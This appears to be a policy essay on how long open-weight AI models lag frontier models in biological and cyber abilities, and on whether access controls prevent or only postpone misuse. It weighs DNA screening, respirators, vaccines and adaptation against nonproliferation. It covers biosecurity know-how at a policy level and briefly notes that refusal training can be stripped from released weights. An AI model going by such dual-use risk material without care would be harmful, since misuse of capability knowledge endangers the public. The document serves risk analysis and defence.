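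SecureBio, a non-profit that writes biosecurity tests, examined GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. On three of four written tests of expert knowledge, the model beat every human expert who had taken them. On the fourth it beat all but one, who had answered only two questions. SecureBio thought the model's refusals probably limited how much it could help novices, and was more concerned that it could help experts to plan.

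Hosting also lets a company notice such use. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then banned and reported the accounts.

### Why there is no firm lag in months

Independent tests suggest that open-weight models are not far behind frontier models. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found the biological capabilities of several open-weight models "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The Next Web reports that SaferAI put GLM-5.2 "a few months" behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. In tests by CAISI, GLM-5.2 also blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models.

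The figure of "a few months" covers two fields together, and AISI's measurement of four to seven months applies only to cyberattacks, so neither gives a figure for biology alone. Such a figure is hard to derive from test scores, because many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer distinguish between models, although some hard ones still do (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, RAND, 2026).

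Refusals also make it harder to date when models reached a given level of knowledge. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, the only model to outscore GPT-5.5 was Claude Opus 4, which was eleven months older. Opus 4 refused more than half the questions and did better on the rest, perhaps because they were easier. An analyst would date this level of knowledge to 2026 if they counted those refusals as failures, but to May 2025 if they ignored them. That difference is larger than most of the lags in this field.

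The lower threshold, CB-1, gives a rough upper limit on the delay. Anthropic first applied its stricter biological safeguards to Opus 4, in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached CB-1. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matches hosted models from December 2025 in general ability. If biological ability roughly follows general ability, an open-weight model passed the level of Opus 4 within 13 months, and perhaps much sooner. On that assumption, the delay for CB-1 is already over for anyone with a server.

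For CB-2, by contrast, the delay has not begun, because Anthropic does not consider that any of its models has reached the threshold. Guerra makes a similar point in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), where she says that most dangerous thresholds in biology "have not yet been crossed". Defenders then have

time left = time until a hosted model reaches the threshold + lag of open models

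and neither term has a reliable value.

Private users with one graphics card probably have to wait longer, because small models are weakest at storing facts, and the tests SecureBio uses rely heavily on facts. General ability took two to seven months to reach one-card models in 2026, so biological ability may take longer than that. However, this reasoning concerns general language models. Specialised models that design biological sequences can be quite small, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* explains, and academic groups publish some openly. Guerra considers open biological tools and data more worrying than those of drug companies, which already restrict access. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) predicts that gaps in data will widen the divide between open and proprietary systems, which would lengthen the lag for specialised models.

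Better measurements may take a long time to develop. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues compared developers' evaluations of 37 open-weight model families, released from 2025 to April 2026, with four criteria for testing models that anyone can modify. Only one family's evaluations met all four criteria, and most met none (*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, 2026).

### Keeping the knowledge out of the weights

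An open-weight model might never acquire the dangerous ability if its developer filtered the relevant texts out of its training data. The experiment by EleutherAI and AISI suggests that this can work in biology, because the filtered models resisted a great deal of retraining.

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes one method that lowered scores on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge while largely preserving general ability. But a low score shows only that the model fails those questions. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model, and retraining recovers more knowledge after unlearning than after filtering of the training data.

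The practical difficulty with filtering training data is deciding what to leave out, since the same literature is also useful in medicine. BioTIER contains 542 prompts that experts have sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. It is intended to guide decisions about which training data to exclude, as well as refusals.

If every leading open developer filtered its training data, the lag in biology could become much longer than the general lag, but one developer that didn't would end the extra delay. Filtering doesn't affect models that are already public, so it is most useful for knowledge near the CB-2 threshold.

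### What novices achieved in a laboratory

High test scores may not show how much practical help a model gives. Leading experts averaged 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about laboratory problems, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices with AI assistance scored 28%, which was higher than the experts but only about half the 55 to 61% that recent models scored alone.

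Even less of the models' ability carried over to physical work. Between June and August 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory to 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

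The main outcome in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

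The trial was too small for an outcome this rare. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after seeing the results, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

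The results best fit a modest benefit for novices using models of that generation, though it could be zero and is unlikely to be very large. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits the common view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, picked up by watching and practising. But SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary by Homeland Security Newswire. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but they will do little for novices who lack practical skill.

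The trial included Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out CB-1, so it is some evidence that Anthropic's precaution came before the danger. The models in the trial are well over a year old, so it is weak evidence about today's hosted models. It may be a better guide to the open-weight models of 2026, several of which match the hosted models the participants used in general capability.

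A real attacker would also face obstacles that the trial left out. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, and simplified some tasks. Guerra describes information as one small step in a long process that also includes obtaining materials, building and testing an agent, and releasing it. Few people have both the skill and the wish to do all this, which is why informed people still disagree about how much AI changes the risk, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The trial provides very little evidence about trained teams, because experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

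### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, which gives those suppliers a chance to stop a dangerous project. According to Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, suppliers usually compare an order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, they investigate the customer and the purpose before deciding whether to make the sequence. Many suppliers do this under a common protocol, but Gammack complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a competitor who skips the checks may win the order.

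The United States has begun to make screening compulsory. On 5 November 2026 it published a policy under which federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers who screen orders and verify customers. The government will phase the policy in over 340 days, to October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that several biosecurity experts praised the policy, but that Drew Endy of Stanford University warns that the federal standards institute, NIST, has to do a lot of work quickly without assured funding. The policy does not cover buyers without federal funding, and it only encourages manufacturers to take back older machines.

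The November policy covers federal grantees, so a law would have to cover everyone else. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would make screening compulsory for all gene-synthesis suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. After the November policy came out, NTI was still urging Congress to act, in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Other countries would also have to follow. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that American rules could spread because foreign suppliers want American customers.

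The checks also need improvement, because AI can help design sequences that look unlike anything in a database. A federal standard was due to change on 13 October from screening for resemblance to screening for function. Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that, eleven days before the change, suppliers still had no official guidance on how to screen for function.

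### Respirators, monitoring and vaccines

Unlike most medical defences, respirators, which are masks that filter out fine airborne particles, work against an airborne disease that nobody has identified. The American national stockpile held about 12 million disposable N95 respirators in March 2020, when officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. By January 2022, after 22 months with emergency budgets and factories already running at full capacity, it held more than 750 million, still only about a fifth of the estimate. The government then gave away 400 million. Disposable respirators typically have a shelf life of around five years, so any left from the 2021 purchases are now due for replacement.

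Disease monitoring can reveal an outbreak before hospitals fill up. In September 2020 the CDC, the American public health agency, started a national programme to test wastewater, and 17 months later it had more than 400 sites. Such programmes mostly look for particular known pathogens. To notice an unfamiliar one, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and search it for anything suspicious. SecureBio and others have done this, but extending it to a whole country requires many more samples and health authorities who will act on an ambiguous signal.

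Vaccines take the longest to prepare. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a target of having a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. For COVID-19, 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and Britain's authorisation of the first vaccine to complete large trials. Designing a vaccine was quick, and the first volunteer received a dose of one candidate after 65 days. Most of the remaining time went into trials and manufacturing.

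The 100 days begin only when an outbreak does, so they cannot be completed during any lead over open-weight models. That lead has to be used for preparation, which means testing prototype vaccines for each of the roughly 25 families of viruses that infect people, and setting up trial sites that can start at once and factories that can switch products. This work takes many years, and some of it has been reversed. In August 2025 the American health department began to wind down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that had been fastest in 2020. Vaccines also take time to reach people after they are authorised. A year after Britain's authorisation, just over half the world's population had received at least one dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

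### What fits into 6, 12 or 24 months

RAND (2026) recommends nine measures, including managed access to AI models, screening of biological orders, early warning of outbreaks and rapid response to them. It cautions that some will take years to build and several will lose their effect if the United States acts alone. New institutions also need time. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in November 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, still has most of its work to do.

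The following estimates count from December 2026. They assume that governments start immediately and work at about the pace of the examples above.

| Defence | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | US policy partly in force | US policy in force for federally funded researchers | US law for all buyers possible, other countries uneven |
| Respirators | Contracts and first deliveries | A reserve for some essential workers | Hundreds of millions in one rich country |
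| Disease monitoring | More tests at existing sites | Some new sites | A national network, with partial ability to spot unknown pathogens |
| Vaccines within 100 days | No substantial change | Progress on a few prototypes | Prototypes for some virus families, too few factories worldwide |

Six months would be too short to complete any of these defences. Twelve months would be enough for one, a rule that the United States has already written, if NIST gets the money to carry it out. Going from 12 months to 24 makes the most difference for respirators, because a government can buy them without waiting for a scientific advance or another country's consent. Respirators also work equally well against a natural pandemic, so they keep some of their value if the estimate of the lag is wrong.

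## Whether a delay prevents misuse or only postpones it

A delay of six months leaves many hospitals with unpatched machines and most biological defences unfinished. If attackers then get the ability they wanted all along, access controls may have changed nothing but the date of the attacks. This objection, the postponement argument, runs as follows:

1. Once a developer has built a model with a given ability, others can match it at a falling cost.
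2. The ability therefore reaches everyone who wants it, including people who intend harm.
3. It does as much harm when it arrives late as it would have done earlier.
4. A delay therefore gains nothing lasting.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept much of this argument, but not its full conclusion. In an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that public models are at most a few months behind the frontier. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. But they also think a short restriction could give defenders useful time.

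### Testing the premises

The evidence for falling costs is strong. The computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, according to an estimate that Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) cite in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Running a model gets cheaper too, as the one-card models of 2026 show, although the largest open-weight models are still out of reach for most people. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, as Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

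Even when a model is cheap to build, people can run it at home only if somebody publishes the weights. If only a few companies can build such a model, all of them might withhold it. As the cost falls, more developers can build and publish one, so it becomes more likely that at least one will. Suppose each capable developer independently has a 20% chance of publishing. The chance that at least one publishes is then 49% with three developers and 89% with ten. Real developers are not independent, since one government can restrain several of them at once. So far, however, the American review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight models, a gap that MacCarthy (2026) criticises in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

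For cyberattacks, it is reasonable to assume that an ability will spread once a hosted model has it. The assumption is less safe in biology, because developers may be able to keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights, and an attacker who has the knowledge still needs materials and laboratory skill.

The argument's weakest claim is that late harm equals early harm. Between April and August 2026, Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox. Someone who downloaded GLM-5.3 at the end of August could not use those flaws against an up-to-date browser, but could have used them in April with an equally capable model. The amount of harm depends on how many targets are still exposed when attackers get the ability, so the claim holds if defenders do nothing in the meantime.

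A delay can prevent some harm even if defences never improve. Suppose criminals use a new tool to extort a fixed sum each month from organisations that never improve their defences. If the criminals start six months later, those organisations keep six months' worth of money and don't have to pay it later. The delay merely postpones the harm if attackers would eventually hit every target once and then stop.

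### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that dangerous abilities get cheaper and spread, and concludes that society should prepare for their arrival. Toner works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She agrees that advanced AI could make very destructive attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt them, and that society cannot reliably stop them. She considers this reasoning common among people who worry about AI safety, but she rejects its next step, that only strict nonproliferation (keeping the ability from spreading at all) can manage the risk.

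Her objection depends on what a policy targets. A frontier target is the best model of the moment, whatever it can do. Each new frontier model takes more computing power than the last, so only a few organisations can build one and a government can keep track of them. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. That ability gets easier to reproduce every year, so a government trying to contain it has to watch more and more people and machines. Misuse depends on fixed capabilities, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the attack.

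Toner compares this with nuclear weapons. Governments can restrict enriched uranium because a bomb needs a lot of it and few facilities can make it. If the amount needed fell every year, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

She therefore proposes to treat the lag as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. In symbols:

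buffer = date of wide availability − date on which the ability is clearly foreseeable

Society can lengthen the buffer at either end. Limited restrictions delay wide availability, and Toner supports the current practice, where companies keep the newest models private and open equivalents follow later. Better forecasts let preparations start earlier. For example, if a trial shows that a model can almost give novices useful help with a biological weapon, preparations can begin before any model fully has that ability. In her 2025 essay, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to having it.

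Forecasts can also be badly wrong. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index, so someone planning by that trend would have expected the first hosted model with its level of ability in about November 2026. By the end of August, anyone could already download GLM-5.3, an open model that was similarly good at building exploits. Even at the low end of Epoch's estimate of the lead, most of the time between the two releases would have passed before the planner expected the hosted model.

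Many of the preparations Toner has in mind do not involve AI, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for economic recovery after a large cyberattack, and stockpiling protective equipment. In *Helen Toner*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, she adds ordinary police work, such as detecting a terrorist plot early. She expects a dangerous transition in which attackers move first, because a teenager can use a new model as soon as it comes out, while thousands of infrastructure operators have to work through old code and complicated update schedules. But she thinks it helps to plan for a transition rather than a permanent state of danger.

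Toner does not claim that this will be enough. The buffer could be too short, or the operators of critical systems could find change too difficult. Somebody could also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which might leave no buffer at all. The fine-tuning that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 is a mild example. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats, economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil all arrive within a few years.

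Her argument is convincing against restrictions meant to last indefinitely. It does not show that a delay of several months is long enough to be useful, which depends on how fast defenders reduce the number of exposed targets.

### An illustration of what a delay removes

A simple model shows how much depends on that speed. The model is only an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions. Suppose defenders learn of an ability on day 0 and start work at once, and that the number of exposed targets then falls by the same proportion every month:

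exposed targets after t months = E₀ × e^(−t/T)

E₀ is the number at the start. T is the time constant, the number of months after which about 37% of the targets remain exposed. Attackers get the ability after a delay of D months. From then on, the harm they do each month is proportional to the number of targets still exposed. Adding up the harm from month D onwards gives

total harm with the delay ÷ total harm without it = e^(−D/T)

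The delay cuts the first D months off the curve. What remains has the same shape as the full curve, but starts lower.

| Delay | T = 3 months | T = 12 months | T = 24 months | T = 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 85% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| 6 months | 14% | 61% | 78% | 90% |
| 12 months | 2% | 37% | 61% | 82% |
| 24 months | 0.03% | 14% | 37% | 67% |

The table gives the share of the harm that remains. A time constant of three months might suit software that updates itself, and 24 months might suit organisations that have to schedule every interruption. A six-month delay leaves about 14% of the harm in the fast case and 78% in the slow one.

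These percentages understate how much the delay helps organisations that adapt slowly. In the fast case, the delay avoids as much harm as attackers would have done in 2.6 months at their initial rate. In the slow case it avoids 5.3 months' worth, because the targets would have been almost fully exposed throughout the delay. For targets that never adapt, it avoids the full six months' worth, but afterwards they suffer harm at the original rate for as long as they exist.

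A mix of fast and slow targets responds to a delay much as slow targets alone would. If half the targets have a time constant of 3 months and the other half 24 months, a six-month delay leaves 71% of the total harm, and 98% of that remaining harm falls on the slow half. Figures for how quickly browsers and cloud services install fixes are therefore a poor guide to how much harm a delay prevents overall.

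The results also depend on defenders starting on day 0. If they act only after attacks begin, the number of exposed targets doesn't start to fall until month D. The total harm is then the same as without a delay, only later, and the postponement argument is right. If defenders start late but before the attacks, they lose only part of the delay's benefit. For example, if defenders with a time constant of 3 months do nothing for the first three months of a six-month delay, 37% of the harm remains instead of 14%.

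Defenders also do not know how long they have. Suppose the delay averages six months but has the same chance of ending each day. Then 33% of the harm remains in the fast case and 80% in the slow one. Fast defenders lose more from the uncertainty because a very short delay removes most of their advantage, while a very long one adds little.

Commey uses the same kind of assumption to calculate the chance that selected defenders finish their work before attackers get an equal model and before the developer releases its own:

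chance of success = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. In one of his examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, so a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time. Making the head start unlimited barely changes the result, because the attackers do not have to wait for the developer. A hosted provider is in this situation when it extends its restrictions after an equal open-weight model has come out.

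Assuming a constant rate of improvement is probably too optimistic. Organisations that are easy to protect act early, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard to protect. Some servers have no owner to update them, and new code adds flaws. The model also suits many separate cyberattacks better than a pandemic, which needs only one successful release. For a pandemic, the time gained matters if people use it to prepare vaccines, respirators or monitoring that limit the outbreak.

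### Lasting restrictions or resilience

The best-known case for nonproliferation is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. The paper proposes that a technology should spread freely if it mainly helps defenders, but that governments should limit it if it mainly helps attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

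The paper puts AI for biological weapons and for attacks on infrastructure in the restricted class. Developing a cure takes longer than releasing a pathogen, and infrastructure operators often leave software unpatched for years. The paper acknowledges that frequently updated software such as Chrome is better protected, which fits the illustration's distinction between fast and slow targets.

The paper recommends that governments track advanced AI chips, that companies protect their weights from theft, and that providers use refusals, monitoring and identity checks to keep attackers from using hosted models. It also suggests an international agreement not to publish the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

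Most of these measures do not address the way abilities spread in 2026. Tracking data-centre chips can limit who trains a frontier model, but not what someone runs on a gaming card. Protecting Mythos Preview from theft did not stop Z.ai from building and publishing a model with similar exploit skills. Only the agreement on weights would block this route, and its proposed threshold may already be out of date. Recent models outscore leading virologists on a written test, and open-weight models are close behind the frontier in biology. An agreement would need a higher threshold, such as the ability to help experts develop a new weapon.

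The April 2025 version of the paper states that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and gives policymakers time to build resilience, though Toner reads the paper as a call to prevent the spread of such models indefinitely. That version also mentions stockpiles of protective equipment, which are on Toner's list too. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether to seek a delay than about how much control to accept to get it. Toner finds in conversation that many people who argue for nonproliferation want a delay of a year or two, partly because they expect AI to progress so fast that the restrictions would not be needed for long.

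Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about what the controls would become. They consider a government intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens toolmakers instead of attackers, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Voluntary tests before release score low on this scale. A serious attempt to keep an ability from spreading would score high, because the government would have to license open-weight releases and perhaps API access. These restrictions would grow with each new model.

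They cite American controls on encryption as a warning. The government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. If the controls had lasted, they would have weakened a technology that now protects almost everyone.

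Kapoor and Narayanan's precedent for resilience is the automated search for software flaws. Tools such as fuzzers have outperformed people at this for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them too, and had the advantage of knowing their own systems. The precedent is helpful but incomplete, because after a fuzzer crashes a program, someone with rare skills still has to turn the crash into an attack. Models such as Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 can sometimes do that too, which removes an obstacle that limited earlier attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect a difficult transition for schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies.

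They also admit that their proposal is politically weak. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they consider the American government bad at all three. If they are right, the number of exposed targets will fall slowly, and a few months of delay will prevent only a modest share of the harm, although slow defenders would be worse off without the delay.

Bernardi and colleagues give a more systematic account of what adaptation involves. They trace harm through a chain of events in which developers create an ability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Refusals and delayed releases act on the first two links. The paper calls these capability-modifying interventions. Adaptation acts on the rest of the chain, and takes three forms:

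- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. Police forces that cooperate across borders can make extortion riskier for a ransomware gang.
- Defence keeps the use from succeeding. A hospital can install fixes, train its staff to recognise fraudulent messages, and give few people access to sensitive systems.
- Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds. Backup power and plans for restoring systems keep patients safer while technicians repair the network.

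The illustration counts only exposed targets, so it mostly represents defence. Better policing would also lower the number of attacks, and better recovery plans would lower the damage from each one, whichever flaw the attackers used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "adaptation" more narrowly, for changes that make society less vulnerable to future shocks. It has a separate category, "absorption", for measures that keep essential functions going during a shock.

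Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to repeat a cycle of assessing a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. They recommend staged releases because these leave more time for the cycle. They also point out that society took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. People can know about a threat without acting on it, so the case where defenders react only after an attack is realistic.

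In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings Institution collection of essays by American and Chinese scholars, Zheng Lefeng argues in response to Chan that the methods of nuclear nonproliferation do not transfer to AI because models are cheap to copy and have many civilian uses. He would limit international controls to the most catastrophic uses. Many countries would have to take part, since attackers could otherwise turn to the least regulated system.

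Z.ai has helped to write a framework that could link the length of a delay to the state of society's defences. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) base the decision to publish a model's weights on the model's capability, the likely attackers, the setting in which people will use it and societal resilience. Under such a rule, a developer could hold back an exploit-building model until software makers had fixed the most dangerous flaws, instead of for a fixed two weeks. But the framework is voluntary, and a competitor with an equal model could publish first.

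### Whom the controls delay

Commey points out that restrictions delay only people who have no other way to get a similar model. The arguments so far leave out these differences in access by treating all attackers alike and all defenders alike. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal weights, buy access through an intermediary, or train a substitute, but a small hospital or a volunteer maintainer usually can't. If skilled attackers find substitutes faster than scattered defenders do, a restriction gives those attackers an advantage.

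At his illustrative rates, skilled attackers need an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute, and defenders outside the selected group need 1.43. After one year of restrictions, about 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have found one. An immediate release would have made a difference to the other 39% of skilled attackers and half of the defenders. But it would also have given the model to nearly all opportunistic attackers, who would use a free and easy tool but not go to much trouble to find one.

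Access controls probably protect best against this last group, the opportunists. They are also the most likely to depend on a gaming card, so they face a longer wait for a model that runs on one card. Refusal training can discourage some of them even after a model is released, although a skilled user can remove it. The harm they would do is hard to estimate, because crime figures from before such tools existed do not include people who lacked the skill to try.

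Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights immediately with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start before publication in 31%, lasting control in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Lasting control was best in 8% of cases with a narrow range and 32% with a wide one. It did better when opportunistic misuse was severe and skilled attackers were slow to find substitutes.

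### Newer models, overlapping threats and complacency

Defenders with access to the best hosted models will be ahead of attackers with open-weight ones for as long as the lag lasts. Toner thinks that defenders can, to some extent and in some cases, use a newer model to counter what attackers attempt with an older one. A better model can find flaws before a weaker one does and draft the fixes, but it cannot make a hospital restart its machines or a factory produce a vaccine sooner. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, she puts more weight on ready-made defensive tools that operators of water plants and power grids can use without understanding AI. The newest model also helps only the defenders who can get it, and attackers gain the same abilities after the next lag.

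Overlapping threats can cancel much of the benefit of a delay. Frontier cyber ability has been doubling every four to six months, about the time open-weight models take to catch up, so defenders may face a new problem before they have dealt with the last one. If a team with a time constant of 3 months divides its effort equally between two abilities, its time constant for each becomes 6 months, and the harm that remains after a six-month delay rises from 14% to 37%. With four abilities, the time constant is 12 months and the remaining harm is 61%, as shown in the 12-month column of the table.

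Some defences reduce this problem because they work against many threats. Tested backups help after any ransomware attack, and respirators protect against any airborne disease. Preparing these defences is a better use of a short delay than starting a separate programme for each new ability, unless one threat is both close and severe.

A delay may also make people complacent. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a country that relies on restrictions and neglects its defences will suffer more "when the dam eventually breaks", for instance after a discovery that makes training much cheaper. Security spending is harder to justify when there are no attacks. On this view, a few early attacks with weak tools could help by prompting organisations to prepare for stronger attacks.

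Experience is mixed on whether people prepare before harm occurs. Software companies with early access to Mythos Preview fixed record numbers of flaws without waiting for an attack, but governments let pandemic preparations lapse even after a pandemic. The software companies may have acted because they had a list of specific flaws in their own products and good reason to expect attackers to find them soon. A general warning about future AI gives a hospital board much less to act on.

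Complacency among defenders is therefore a reason to give them dates and concrete evidence, but only a weak reason to let attackers have the ability sooner. A public demonstration on a test network can show what is coming without harming anyone. A regularly updated estimate of the lag would give organisations a deadline. Keeping test results secret makes the delay less useful, because defenders cannot tell when it began or when it is likely to end.

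### What each month of control costs

Access controls also affect people who intend no harm. After the break-in of July 2026, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 only because hosted models had, according to Commey, refused to analyse the records of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. The records contained real attack commands and exploit code.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a trade-off between use and misuse. A filter that withholds virology from terrorists also withholds it from students and from scientists who study treatments. If society can adapt to the misuse, it can allow more beneficial use. Some benefits depend on having the model's weights. Besides privacy, Tse and colleagues mention use in places without reliable internet and versions for speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect.

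Controls also give power to whoever runs them. A provider that decides who may use the best model can favour its own customers, withdraw access or read what users submit. Commey notes that restrictions protect a provider's subscription income whether or not they make anyone safer, so a company may prefer tighter restrictions than are good for society. Developers of open-weight models have the opposite incentive, since they gain users from a release and other people suffer most of the harm from misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about governments, which could end up deciding what research people may publish.

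Better rules can reduce some of these burdens. Commey suggests that hospitals, power companies and incident responders keep an approved model on their own machines for emergencies, or arrange in advance for a provider to lift its model's refusals for identified staff. Clear access criteria and quick decisions would help small defenders who now have to wait for someone else to scan their code. These changes would not help users who cannot or will not identify themselves, such as dissidents or anonymous researchers.

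The illustration can show how long such costs are worth paying. If defenders use the time, each further month of delay prevents less harm than the one before, because fewer targets remain exposed. Let m be the harm that attackers would do in the first month without a delay, and c the monthly cost of the controls. Another month is worth its cost until

D = T × ln(m ÷ c)

If the initial harm is four times the monthly cost, the controls are worth keeping for about 4 months when T is 3 months and for about 33 months when T is 24 months. Open-weight models catch up with hosted models in much less than 33 months, so for slow organisations the delay ends long before the controls would stop being worth keeping.

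Extending the delay would require controls on open weights, which would cost more per month. If they cost twice as much, the worthwhile delay for slow organisations would fall to about 17 months. It would fall further if governments had to watch more people as the ability got cheaper, as Toner expects.
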